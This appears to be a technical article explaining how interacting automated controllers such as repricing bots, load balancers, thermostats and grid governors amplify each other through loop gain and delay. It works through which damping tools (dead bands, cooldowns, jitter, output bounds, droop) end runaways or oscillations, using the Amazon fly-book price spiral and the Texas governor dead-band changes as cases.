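# Damping designs that stop automated controllers from amplifying each other

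## How controllers amplify each other, and which tools can stop it

An automated controller is a program or device that measures something and changes an output in response, without a person deciding each time. Examples include a thermostat, the governor of a power plant, a router that picks paths for internet traffic, and a program that resets an online shop's prices. Many controllers share their surroundings with others that different people built. When controller A acts, it may change the quantity that controller B measures. B then responds, which changes what A measures. Engineers call this closed loop of cause and effect feedback. A controller's counterpart is the other controller in the loop, which usually belongs to someone else.

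Feedback is usually useful. On early steam engines, a governor with spinning weights closed the throttle as the engine sped up and opened it as the engine slowed, which kept the speed nearly constant under changing loads. Electricity grids rely on many nested feedback loops of this kind. Taft's *Grid Structure Loops* contrasts these designed loops with unplanned ones, which form when equipment under different managers acts on the same wires, or when one organisation's process feeds another's. Unplanned loops can go unnoticed until the grid behaves strangely. Damping, in the broad sense, is any design that shrinks disturbances in a loop or at least keeps them from growing.

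### Loop gain, delay and two different faults

The most useful number to know about a loop is its loop gain, which measures how much larger or smaller a disturbance is after passing once through all the controllers that react to each other. A disturbance dies out if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose a seller raises a price by $10 and other sellers' reactions lead to a further rise of $5. The loop gain is 0.5, so later passes add $2.50, $1.25 and so on, and the price settles after rising by $20 in total. With a loop gain of 1.5, the passes add $15, $22.50, $33.75 and so on, and the price never settles.

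The direction of the controllers' reactions matters as well as their size. If each reaction pushes in the same direction as the disturbance and the loop gain is above 1, the disturbance grows without limit in one direction, which is called a runaway. If the reactions push back, the disturbance returns with its sign reversed, so that too hot becomes too cold. A disturbance that returns smaller fades after a few swings, but if it returns larger, the swings grow and the loop oscillates. Runaway and oscillation can look alike to somebody who knows only that a number has left its sensible range, but they need different tools, and several of the standard remedies for oscillation have no effect on a runaway.

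Delay can cause an oscillation even when every reaction is the right size. Suppose a controller reads a water temperature once a minute and removes exactly the error it reads. If the water is 10 degrees too hot and the reading is fresh, one step removes the error. If the reading is a minute old, the controller keeps cooling after the water has reached the right temperature, and the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and repeats indefinitely. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow, to −20 and then to +40. With a one-minute delay, halving each correction makes the oscillation die away, and the error runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on.

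A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction, so a loop that calms slow drifts may amplify fast swings. Engineers therefore treat loop gain as varying with the speed of the disturbance. Delays add up when a signal passes through several organisations. Taft blames these accumulated delays, combined with unplanned loops, for price oscillations in field trials of grids that coordinate equipment through markets. The danger is in loops that update every 15 minutes or faster, and it may never appear in day-ahead arrangements.

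### A runaway: the book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a member of a Berkeley biology laboratory looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on fruit fly development. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes how he watched the page for days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules by dividing one price by the other.

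Once a day, the seller profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than bordeebook. He guessed that bordeebook didn't own one and would buy it elsewhere if an order came in, relying on its better customer ratings to win a buyer at the higher price.

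The two pricing ratios multiply to give a loop gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268. After n rounds the price is the starting price times 1.268ⁿ, so it doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.268 = 2.9 rounds, or just under three days. This fits Eisen's readings, in which bordeebook's price rose 27% in a single round, from nearly $2.8 million to $3,536,675.57. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The reset did not change the loop gain, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. At the old ratios, bordeebook's price would have climbed from $134.97 back to its peak in about 51 rounds.

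Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, describe simple if-then repricers of this type as still far more common in online retail than programs that learn. The dashboards they studied let a seller set a price at a chosen distance from a rival's. Repricing is now faster, and Amazon's *Automate Pricing*, a free tool for sellers, usually processes a price change in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a move, a full round takes half an hour, so the fly book's price would double in about 87 minutes and those 51 rounds would take a little over a day.

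Runaway amplification can also occur in systems without prices. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes a computing case in which trying to recover from one host machine's failure causes a burst of network traffic, which the monitoring software interprets as more host failures. The loop gain is the number of false failures that each recovery triggers, and if it is above one, the recovery effort spreads by itself.

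### What each tool does to the runaway

Most of the damping tools leave the booksellers' loop as it was, and it is worth seeing exactly why.

A dead band is a range of measured values within which a controller takes no action. If each program ignored any difference of less than 10% between its present price and the price its rule called for, prices would still climb. Each move by one seller puts the other's target 27% above its present price, which is outside the dead band. A band wider than 27% would stop the climb, but it would leave bordeebook's copy at roughly profnath's price, without the mark-up that bordeebook needed to cover the cost of buying the book. Hysteresis, which sets separate thresholds for starting an action and for reversing it, would not help because the price never turns back.

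Jitter is a random delay that keeps many controllers from acting at the same moment. Here it would change when each program reprices but leave both ratios the same. If one program ran twice between two moves by the other, its second run would change nothing because its price would already be on target, so random timing might occasionally delay a round. The price would still double every 2.9 completed rounds.

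A cooldown, or minimum wait between actions, slows the climb. If each program had to wait a week, the price would double in about 20 days and the 51 rounds would take almost a year. An owner would have plenty of time to check the listing, but if nobody did, the price would still reach the same level. A step limit, the largest change a controller may make in one action, has a similar effect. With a limit of 10%, the price grows by a factor of 1.10 a round instead of 1.268, and doubling takes 7.3 rounds.

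An output bound, which is a fixed floor or ceiling on what a controller may set, ends the runaway. This is the "sanity check" that Eisen found missing. If bordeebook's program has a ceiling of $200, profnath's price stops at $199.66. If profnath's program has the ceiling instead, bordeebook's price stops at $254.12. Either seller could have ended the climb without knowing the other's rule or asking for the other's help, and no other limit discussed so far offers that with so few drawbacks.

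Amazon's own tool now has such a limit. Sellers must set a minimum price and may set a maximum. If they set no maximum, the tool keeps offers from going significantly higher than recent prices, according to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?*. This is weaker than a fixed ceiling because, for a rare book with two sellers, the recent prices may be largely the sellers' own, and a slow enough climb could raise the ceiling too. The effect of a limit also depends on what a program does when it reaches it. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, a participant's program could respond to an overshoot by going to the maximum, staying at its current price or dropping to the minimum. If the fly book's sellers used the last option, the price would keep climbing and falling back to the minimum instead of rising without limit.

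The other fix is to change the rule so that the product of the two factors falls below 1. If profnath had charged 0.75 times its rival's price, the product would have been 0.953. Prices would have stopped climbing but then fallen by almost 5% a round, because a pure ratio rule can settle only at zero. A rule with a fixed component avoids both problems. If bordeebook charged $60 plus 0.7 times profnath's price, the loop gain would be about 0.7 and bordeebook's copy would settle near $199. A stray $10 rise would shrink to $7, then $4.90, and eventually disappear.

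Downward price spirals are more common in practice, since most sellers would rather undercut than overprice. Two programs that each undercut the other by 1% halve the price in about 34 rounds. An event study in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% after they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. Pricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which raise the price at intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised prices by 11.4%, protecting the companies' clients from the downward spiral at the buyers' expense.

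A kill threshold, a measured value at which a controller is switched off or paused, also ends a runaway, by taking one program out of the loop. Its mistakes do more harm than a ceiling's. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, on an Amazon forum, Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX asked why Amazon had deactivated a $10.95 book as a possible pricing error while about half a dozen other copies were listed at $11 to $12. The threshold took the book off sale, whereas a ceiling set too low would only have reduced its price.

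### Over-correction, and the tools that end it

Stopping oscillation takes a different set of tools. In McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros*, a question-and-answer column for process engineers, Russ Rhinehart uses a shower to explain the problem. One controller holds the temperature by moving the hot valve, and another holds the total flow by moving the cold valve. When the water is too cool, the temperature controller opens the hot valve, which raises the flow. The flow controller then closes the cold valve, which makes the water too hot. The temperature controller reduces the hot water, the flow drops, and the flow controller opens the cold valve again. If both controllers are tuned to react strongly, each swing is larger than the last.

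The same thing happens when many controllers act on one stale reading. Brooker (2012) describes programs that use stored load figures to distribute requests among servers. The requests herd towards whichever server was quiet at the last refresh. *How useful is old information?* studies a standard theoretical form of the problem, in which each arriving task must choose a processor knowing only the queue lengths from T seconds ago. *Balanced allocation* (2026) lists stale information about distant servers among the conditions that a good scheduling strategy must handle.

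If one server carries 110 requests and another 90, a single dispatcher can even the loads by moving 10. Two dispatchers reading the same figures each move 10, so the loads become 90 and 110, and the next round swaps them back. With three dispatchers, the loads become 80 and 120, and the imbalance doubles every round. Each dispatcher's move would be correct if it were acting alone. Routers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, herded traffic in much this way.

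Jitter can solve this problem completely, though it doesn't help with the booksellers. If random delays spread the dispatchers out, one of them acts first, and the rest read even loads and do nothing. The delays must leave enough time for the load figures to refresh between moves. Otherwise the dispatchers still act on the same stale figures.

A step limit stops the swings from growing. If each of the three dispatchers can move at most 2 requests a round, the busy server's excess over 100 runs 10, 4, −2, 4, −2. Adding a dead band of 3 requests ends the remaining swing, because the dispatchers then do not respond to an excess of −2. A dead band alone is less dependable. A band of 12 requests would leave the original excess of 10 alone, but an excess of 15 would start the doubling again. Having each dispatcher correct only a third of the gap would end the swing at once, but the designer would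 have to know that there were three dispatchers.

The most familiar cases are in buildings. *Control Freak* (Ellis, 2019) describes an air-handling unit with its heating and cooling set points both at 72°F. The heating overshoots, the cooling valve opens and undershoots, and the valves cycle endlessly. The room stays comfortable, but the cycling wastes energy and wears out the valves. Most control systems prevent this by placing the heating set point 1°F below the chosen temperature and the cooling set point 1°F above it. Older thermostats had a mechanical stop that kept the two about 4°F apart. This gap, called a dead band, can be too narrow to help. EDSL, a building-simulation firm, describes a project where heating and cooling units hunted back and forth despite a dead band of 0.5°C, and the engineers proposed a wider one.

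A cooldown stops a controller from over-correcting on delayed readings, provided the wait is longer than the delay. The water controller with the minute-old reading would need only one correction if it waited for the result to appear in its reading before acting again. When three dispatchers act in lockstep, a cooldown only spaces out their over-corrections.

These tools can do harm in the wrong place. For equipment that cycles between heating and cooling, the International Society of Automation recommends limiting how fast set points move and having the controller ignore changes below a threshold. But it warns against using these measures to delay the switch from heating to cooling in a reactor that produces its own heat, where cooling late is dangerous. Taft objects more broadly. He advises grid designers not to suppress oscillations with tight output limits, which waste much of what rooftop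 solar panels and batteries could contribute, or with improvised filters that block fast changes. He would remove the unnecessary loops instead. He is right about filters, because they add delay, which may have caused the oscillation. But removing loops requires an authority that can decide who controls what, which a grid may have and two rival booksellers do not.

| Tool | Runaway | Oscillation |
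|---|---|---|
| Dead band | No effect unless wider than the gap each reaction opens | Ends swings smaller than the band |
| Hysteresis | No effect | Ends back-and-forth switching over small movements |
| Cooldown | Slows it | Ends it if the wait outlasts the delay; no cure for controllers in lockstep |
| Jitter | No effect | Ends it if readings refresh between one move and the next |
| Step or rate limit | Slows it | Shrinks the swings; a dead band can end the rest |
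| Output bound | Ends it at the bound | Caps the swings |
| Kill threshold | Ends it by removing a controller | Ends it by removing a controller |
| Rule with lower loop gain | Ends it below 1 | Ends it below 1 |

### Estimating loop gain from outside

To choose from the table, an owner needs a rough idea of the loop gain, but half of the loop usually belongs to someone who will not share the code. The owner can still learn a good deal from their own side of the loop.

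The direct method is a small test step. The owner suspends their own rule, changes their own output by a known amount and records how far the counterpart moves. Had profnath raised its price by $1 off schedule, bordeebook's would have risen by $1.27, and profnath's rule would have responded with a further rise of $1.268. In percentages, the same test gives a ratio of exactly 1, because a 1% rise brings a 1% rise, so the tester would miss the 27% that the mark-up adds on every round. It therefore helps to check first whether the price stays still when nobody disturbs it.

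If the owner has to leave their own rule running, the measurement also includes later passes. A step of 1 then settles at 1 + L + L² + …, which equals 1/(1 − L) for a loop gain L between 0 and 1. A final change of twice the step means a loop gain of 0.5, and ten times the step means 0.9. If the change keeps growing, L is 1 or more, so the tester should set an output bound beforehand. In a related comparison from process engineering, McMillan divides the effect of a controller's output with the other controllers off by its effect with them on. A ratio near 1 means that the others hardly matter. A negative ratio means that they reverse the effect of the controller's own action, which McMillan calls disastrous. Few owners can have a counterpart switched off, but they can compare normal days with days when it happens to be down.

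Loop gain varies with the frequency of a disturbance, so testing with a single step may miss the dangerous range. In *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads*, Maharjan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a small ripple to the supply voltage in models of data-centre power equipment, at frequencies from 5 to 1,000 Hz except for a band around the grid's own frequency. They divided the change in voltage by the resulting change in current to get the impedance at each frequency. The equipment absorbs the ripple where the resistive part of the impedance is positive and reinforces it where that part is negative. In the negative case, an oscillation can grow if the network has too little resistance to offset this.

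The method needs no knowledge of the controller's design, so it suits the sealed models that manufacturers give to grid planners. Maharjan and colleagues tested four models of the battery-backed supplies that feed the servers. None showed negative resistance when the supply passed grid power through almost directly, but three did when it converted all the power to direct current and back. In the team's own model, the resistance near 40 Hz went from about −20 milliohms at 100 megawatts to −150 at 10 megawatts, so a test at full load alone would have understated the problem. The fourth model's resistance stayed positive throughout, which is a good reason to test each product rather than rely on a figure from a similar one. All of these results come from simulation, and they don't establish how closely a sealed model matches the installed equipment.

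Analyzing logs is easier than running tests and disturbs nobody. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They flagged a seller as automated when its prices had changed at least 20 times and had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a target, such as the lowest rival price. They flagged 543 sellers but couldn't confirm which of them used software. The correlation shows who follows whom but doesn't measure how strongly, so a seller that charges 0.9983 times a rival's price gets the same score as one that charges 1.27 times. To get the loop gain, the analyst also has to divide each seller's price by the rival price it follows, as Eisen did.

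Predictions based on logs can also be wrong. In some systems, the ordinary fluctuations of a quantity can be used to predict how it will respond to a small deliberate change. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (Casamayor Pujol, Rouska and Sedlak, 2026) works out when this holds for chains of computer services. In its reference models, when an autoscaler (a controller that adds and removes servers) used hysteresis, predictions from the total amount of work in the system were wrong by at least 41%, and by 190% when the autoscaler reacted about as fast as the queue settled. So another controller's response may be harder to predict from its logs if it is well damped, and a test step is more reliable.

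The last ingredient is the number of controllers that react to the same signal. Each of the three dispatchers would have passed any test alone, and the loop became unstable only because there were three of them. Chen and colleagues found 426 sellers tracking the lowest price and 176 tracking Amazon's, so a newcomer who follows the lowest price should expect more sellers to be reacting to the same signal. Rhinehart points out that several controllers may all be responding to one outside disturbance without affecting each other, so it helps to rule out a shared cause before counting. Interaction produces a regular swing, while outside disturbances tend to leave an irregular pattern.

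Any count of interacting controllers is likely to be too low. Taft gives the example of companies that manage batteries and solar panels for many households. Where their territories overlap, their controllers affect each other through the wires. Estimates also go out of date as the other controllers adapt. A designer who doubts the count can assume a higher one when setting step sizes and delays, and can add an output bound, which holds whatever the loop gain is.

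## Setting dead bands and hysteresis

A thermostat set to 20°C shows the difference between a dead band and hysteresis, terms that engineers sometimes use interchangeably. With a dead band of 1°C either side, the thermostat heats below 19°C, cools above 21°C and does nothing in between. With hysteresis, a heating-only thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and leaves it on until the room reaches 21°C. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

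A room can settle at a temperature inside a dead band, but under hysteresis it keeps cycling, because the heater is always either warming it towards 21°C or letting it cool towards 19°C. A wider gap between the thresholds makes each cycle longer. If the room warms or cools by 1°C in ten minutes, a 2°C gap gives one cycle every 40 minutes and a half-degree gap gives one every ten. The wider gap reduces wear on the heater but exposes the occupants to larger changes in temperature. Hysteresis suits equipment that can only be on or off, such as a boiler or a server, while a dead band suits a controller that can push in either direction or do nothing.

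### How wide to make the gap

The gap between the two thresholds must exceed the sum of the measurement noise, the change the controller's own action causes, and the change other controllers cause by acting at the same moment. If the gap is narrower, a single action can push the reading past the opposite threshold and trigger its own reversal.

Suppose a service runs on ten servers and adds another when the average load passes 70%. Removing a server spreads the same work over nine, which multiplies the load by 10/9. The load must therefore be no higher than 70 × 9/10 = 63% before the removal to stay at or below 70% afterwards. If the owner set the threshold for removing a server at 68%, a removal at 67% would push the load to 74%. The controller would then add the server back, the load would return to 67%, and the cycle would repeat.

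Suppose another team's cost-saving program reads the same load and can also remove a server. If both controllers remove one before either sees the effect of the other's removal, eight servers must carry the work, so the safe threshold for removal falls to 70 × 8/10 = 56%. If both controllers instead add a server at 70%, the load drops to 58%, which would trigger a removal under a 63% threshold but not under a 56% one.

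These figures assume perfect readings. If a reading can be wrong by e points either way, the true load before the removal may be e higher than measured, and the next reading may be e too high. For an upper threshold U, n servers and k simultaneous removals, the lower threshold becomes (U − e)(n − k)/n − e. An error of 2 points lowers the 63% figure to 59.2% and the 56% figure to 52.4%. In the first case, the gap between the thresholds is 10.8 points, of which 4 allow for reading errors and 6.8 for the load that the removal adds to the remaining servers.

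The thresholds also depend on the size of the pool, because each server matters more in a small one. Leaving noise aside, they are:

| Servers running | Remove only below, one controller | Remove only below, two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 23.3% |

A fixed threshold of 56% is safe for two controllers when ten servers are running, but not when the pool has shrunk to five. With five servers at 55% load, removing two would leave the other three at 92%. The threshold is therefore worth recalculating for the smallest pool the owner expects, even where software such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, supplies default settings.

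An owner can measure the noise by recording readings while no controller is acting. How much of the noise the gap must cover depends on how often the controller takes a reading. Suppose a thermometer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and the controller reads it every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If the room is exactly on target, a dead band of 0.2°C either side allows about 390 false triggers a day, and one of 0.4°C allows about one every two days. Averaging four readings would halve the noise if their errors were independent, but it would also add delay.

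The rule also applies to dead bands. Together, the three dispatchers could move 6 requests a round, and their dead band was 6 requests wide, so they could not move the load from above the band to below it in one round. With a fourth dispatcher, the band would have been too narrow. A minimum can also apply to what a controller reports rather than what it does, as in the ARPANET routers' minimum-change rule.

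A controller with a wide gap does not respond to real changes inside it. Just above 56% load, ten servers are doing work that eight could handle at 70%, so the owner may pay for two spare servers indefinitely. A 63% threshold would leave at most one spare. If four controllers could each remove a server at the same moment, the threshold would have to be 42%, which could leave up to four spare. It would probably be cheaper to let only one controller remove servers.

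### How a dead band can keep an oscillation going

A dead band can sustain an oscillation that the controller would otherwise have ended. Suppose the other equipment in a loop returns every swing 10% larger and with its sign reversed, and a damping controller with no dead band removes 40% of the original swing. The loop gain is then 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so every swing dies out.

With a dead band of 10 units either side, the controller takes away 40% of only the part of the swing beyond 10. A swing of 1 unit gets no correction, so it grows by 10% a pass and leaves the band after about 25 passes. It then keeps growing until the correction equals the growth. For a swing of size A, that happens when 0.4(A − 10) = 0.1A, which gives A = 13.3. A swing that starts at 100 shrinks to the same 13.3 and stays there. Engineers call this self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. In this loop its size is proportional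 to the band, so a band of 5 would leave a swing of 6.7.

The same arithmetic shows how a band weakens damping. The controller removes nearly 40% of a very large swing, 20% of a swing of 20 and nothing from a swing below 10. This does little harm if swings fade without the controller. If the other equipment returned each swing at 90% of its size, for example, swings inside the band would still shrink, although by 10% a pass instead of 50%. But if the loop relies on the controller for damping, the band removes that damping while swings are small, so they can start to grow. An owner should therefore find out what small swings do with the controller switched off before setting a band. If they grow, the band will determine the size of the oscillation that remains.

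A sudden jump in the correction at the edge of the band can also cause cycling. If the controller does nothing at 9.9 units and applies a large correction at 10.1, a quantity that hovers near 10 will switch the correction on and off repeatedly. Power plants in Texas had this fault.

### Governors and droop

Alternating current in North America has a target frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than plants supply and rises when they draw less. A turbine's speed follows the grid's frequency, and a plant's governor opposes changes in that speed by adjusting the turbine's power.

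Hundreds of governors respond to the same frequency. If two of them tried to hold exactly 60 Hz and one read the speed slightly too high, that one would keep closing its valve while the other kept opening its own. Engineers prevent this with droop, the percentage change in frequency that moves a unit from no load to full load. The *Frequency Response Initiative Report* (2012) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, describes droop as necessary for generators to run in parallel without competing over load changes. With a 5% droop, the full range takes 3 Hz, so a 600-megawatt (MW) unit adds 20 MW when frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. Each frequency corresponds to one output, and the units share a disturbance in proportion to their size.

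Governors usually also have a dead band, which keeps the machinery from responding to very small frequency changes. Engineers measure it in millihertz (mHz), or thousandths of a hertz. The table gives the extra output of a 600 MW unit with 5% droop if its response starts from zero at the edge of the band.

| Frequency below 60 Hz by | No dead band | 16.67 mHz dead band | 36 mHz dead band |
|---|---|---|---|
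| 30 mHz | 6.0 MW | 2.7 MW | 0 MW |
| 50 mHz | 10.0 MW | 6.7 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 100 mHz | 20.0 MW | 16.8 MW | 13.0 MW |

NERC expresses the same loss as a higher effective droop, which means a weaker response. At 50 mHz off target, a 5% droop setting is effectively 17.64% with the wider band and 7.46% with the narrower one. The loss matters less in a large disturbance because the band is a small part of the total deviation.

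### Texas and the step at the edge

The Texas grid is small compared with the grids to its east and west, so it is especially sensitive to how governors behave. Its operating guides allowed a dead band of up to 36 mHz, a long-standing figure for mechanical governors that owners of newer digital governors also adopted. The guides also required 5% droop without specifying how to combine the two. Many owners programmed a step, so their units did nothing until frequency was 36 mHz off target and then jumped to roughly the output that a 5% droop would have given without a dead band. For a 600 MW unit, the jump is 7.2 MW.

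In March and September 2008, frequency spent as much time at the edges of the band as at any point between them. NERC reports that the steps contributed to generator instability there. The uniform setting made this worse because the stepped units all reacted together, whereas a mixture of dead bands would have spread out their responses. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023) still warns that a step exposes a generator to excessive cycling when frequency stays near the edge.

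On 3 November 2008, the owner of four turbines, with about 7.5% of the grid's average capacity that month, changed their governors to a 16.67 mHz dead band with no step. That band equals one revolution per minute on a 3,600 rpm turbine. The engineers had considered removing the step and keeping the 36 mHz band, but rejected this because the governors would have responded too weakly to moderate disturbances and frequency would have gone back to drifting between the edges of that band.

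To test whether a narrower band makes a governor work harder, NERC calculated how much a hypothetical generator would have moved in response to the frequencies recorded in each year. On the 2008 record, the unit with the narrow band and no step would have moved 35% more than the unit with the wide band and a step. Frequency was steadier in 2009, and the narrow-band unit's total was only 4% above the wide-band unit's 2008 total. In 2010, when more generators had switched, the narrow-band unit's total was 26% below that same 2008 total. NERC credits the new settings for this, although other changes on the grid could also have affected the comparison between years.

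The same figures show why an owner might prefer to let others switch first. On the 2009 record, a unit that kept the wide band would have moved about 36% less than one that switched, while benefiting from the same steadier frequency. A voluntary change is therefore hard to sustain, and some Australian generators did widen their bands.

### The 2015 change and what followed

Texas made the narrower dead band compulsory from 1 April 2015. *Demonstration of PFR Improvement* (2017), a presentation by the state's grid operator, ERCOT, describes the change from 36 to 17 mHz on most units. Frequency was more than 34 mHz off target 2.329% of the time in May 2014 and 0.332% of the time in May 2016.

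That comparison overstates the new band's effect. The figure had already dropped to 0.986% by June 2014, ten months before the rule took effect, and that one-month drop made up two-thirds of the improvement between the two Mays. Averages of the monthly figures are a better guide, and these leave out the unusually bad spring of 2014. The average still fell by about two-thirds, from 1.17% between June 2014 and March 2015 to 0.40% over the first twelve months of the rule.

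The fall was also gradual, from 0.931% in March 2015 to 0.819% in April and 0.253% in July. Owners may have changed their settings at different times. They had plenty of notice, since NERC and the Texas regulator had asked for federal approval of the standard in September 2013 (Federal Register, 2014).

Even the average can't be credited to the dead band alone, because the new standard also set droop requirements and introduced a score for each unit's response to disturbances, with a required average of at least 75% of the expected response. ERCOT lists other changes to frequency control too: batteries supplied a fast regulation service, the operator retuned the central signals that adjust plants' output, and its dispatch calculation took recent frequency errors into account. The narrower band probably helped, since it made more generators respond to smaller deviations, but the monthly figures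 don't show how much.

One side effect of the change was that frequency began to tend towards 60.017 Hz, the upper edge of the new band. ERCOT attributes this to more plants being able to respond at that edge than at the lower one. A wind farm already producing all it can is able to cut its output when frequency is high but cannot raise it when frequency is low. Such plants can stop frequency from rising much beyond 60.017 Hz, but they stop correcting it once it is back inside the band.

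Governors also acted more often, which ERCOT says can burden some plants. In May 2014, a governor with a 36 mHz band would have been active at most 2.3% of the time. In May 2016, frequency was outside a 17 mHz band 32.7% of the time, although many of the governor responses would have been small. This is compatible with the savings NERC calculated for 2010, because NERC's baseline was the unstable frequency of 2008. By 2014, frequency was already steady enough that a unit with a wide band rarely had to move.

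For the other two-thirds of May 2016, frequency was within 17 mHz of the target and governors with the new band corrected nothing. Even after a large disturbance, governors alone do not restore 60 Hz, because they act only outside the band. According to NERC, slower central controls restore it by sending new instructions every two to six seconds, and they may need 5 to 15 minutes, or longer, to finish. A grid should therefore have a dead band in its fastest controllers only if something else corrects the remaining error.

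### Whether to let some plants widen the band again

Dead-band limits differ between grids. In 2012, NERC recommended 16.67 mHz for existing generators, but its 2023 guideline still recommends a maximum of 36 mHz on the eastern and western grids. Quebec permits no intentional dead band. The Texas limit is 17 mHz for most units and 34 mHz for steam and hydro turbines with mechanical governors.

*Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region*, a 2026 draft from Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards on the Texas grid, keeps the 17 mHz dead-band limit for most generators. It would allow 36 mHz for units that do not qualify to provide operating reserves, the spare capacity held for emergencies, if the grid operator first approves in writing. Setting a digital governor so that its response jumps at the edge of the dead band would count as a violation of the highest severity.

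The ballot on the draft ran from 14 to 29 June 2026 (Coyne, 2026, *SAR-013 Public Comment and Ballot Period*). On 27 August, *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) listed the standards with future effective dates, and the revision was not among them. The previous version, which Texas RE dates to July 2020, contains no such exception.

The exception could bring back the problem of owners who leave the work to others. According to Texas RE's *Standard Drafting Team's Responses to Comments*, ERCOT intends to discourage this by barring units with the wider band from ancillary services, the paid services that keep the grid stable. This would do little to deter owners whose units did not qualify for those services anyway. A commenter from the Brazoria County Solar Project supported the exception but worried that the wider band might become the default. The commenter asked for published approval criteria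 and rules on how long each approval would last. The drafting team left both out of the standard and suggested that outreach could cover them later.

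## Setting cooldowns and minimum waiting times

A cooldown stops a controller from acting again before its last action has had time to affect its readings. For example, suppose a controller checks a swimming pool's chlorine sensor once a minute and adds a dose whenever the reading is low, but each dose takes ten minutes to mix and reach the sensor. If the pool is one dose short, the controller adds a dose, sees no change a minute later and adds another, so it has added ten by the time the first one registers. A cooldown of just over ten minutes would limit it to one.

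### How long to wait

As a basic rule, a controller should wait longer between actions than the effect of an action takes to appear. That time includes delays in the equipment, in the spread of the effect and in the measurement. If the controller averages its readings over five minutes, the wait must be about five minutes longer. If another party reacts to the action, its response is part of the effect. A seller who changes a price and checks again after ten minutes will usually miss the response of a rival whose pricing program runs once an hour.

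Many quantities approach their new level gradually, which makes it harder to tell when an action has taken effect. The time constant of such a response is the time it takes to complete 63% of the change. A controller that acts again after one time constant still measures 37% of the original error and corrects for it, although its first action was enough. If it waits three time constants, the unnecessary correction is only 5% of the original error.

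An owner can find the right wait by running the same kind of test step that measures loop gain and timing how long the reading takes to settle. The longest settling time from tests under different conditions is the safest to use. When the wait ends, the controller should act on a fresh reading, since one stored at the start would bring back the delay that the cooldown was meant to cover.

### Keeping interacting loops at different speeds

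Two controllers can disturb each other even when each waits long enough for its own actions to take effect. In *Five Rules*, McMillan recommends that the response times of interacting loops differ by more than a factor of five. Where one controller sets the target for another, the second should respond at least five times as fast as the first. The fast loop then nearly settles before the slow one changes much.

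Under this rule, each loop must take more than five times as long to settle as the next fastest one. In a shower with separate controllers for flow and temperature, if the flow loop settles in 4 seconds, the temperature loop must take more than 20. A third interacting loop would need more than 100 seconds and a fourth more than eight minutes, so settling times grow quickly as loops are added. The loops' owners must also agree on whose will be slower, because two loops can't each be five times slower than the other.

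McMillan also limits the delay that a controller itself adds. The interval between readings should be less than a fifth of the dead time (the time before any effect shows) or of the time constant, whichever is longer. The same limit applies to any filter that smooths the readings. For the pool, both must be under two minutes. A controller with a long cooldown should therefore still take readings often.

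### How often a system may switch

Some controllers switch between several modes, such as a main and a backup controller. Rapid switching can make disturbances grow even if each mode is stable, meaning that disturbances die out when the system stays in that mode. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999) that switching among stable linear modes is safe if switches are rare enough on average, even if they occasionally come in quick bursts.

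The proof uses a measure, V, of how far the system is from rest, similar to energy. In every mode, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λ₀t), where t is time and λ₀ is a decay rate shared by all modes. Each mode has its own version of V, so switching modes can multiply the value by up to some factor μ. After N switches in a time T, V is at most μᴺ × e^(−2λ₀T) times its starting value.

The theorem limits the number of switches in any period of length T:

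N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, or average wait between switches, and N₀ allows for bursts. Putting this limit into the bound on V shows that V eventually dies away if

τ > ln μ / (2λ₀)

For example, if V halves every minute and a switch can multiply it by up to 8, the average wait between switches must exceed ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 minutes to guarantee that V shrinks over time. Switching every two minutes could double V each cycle, while switching every four minutes at least halves it.

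The allowance for bursts needs some care because three quick switches could multiply V by 8³ = 512. If V is an energy-like measure, the swing becomes about 23 times as large. The theorem guarantees that this swing will fade, but it may destroy the equipment first.

An average limit is also weaker than a fixed one. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example in which a minimum wait is safe if it applies to every switch but unsafe if it holds only on average. An owner who replaces "at least ten minutes between switches" with "no more than six switches an hour" should therefore check the system again. The formula above covers both cases, but a shorter wait found by testing fixed intervals may not cover the average case. For loops with delays, Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems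 with State and Switching Delays*, guarantee stability only when the delays stay below certain limits and the average wait is long enough.

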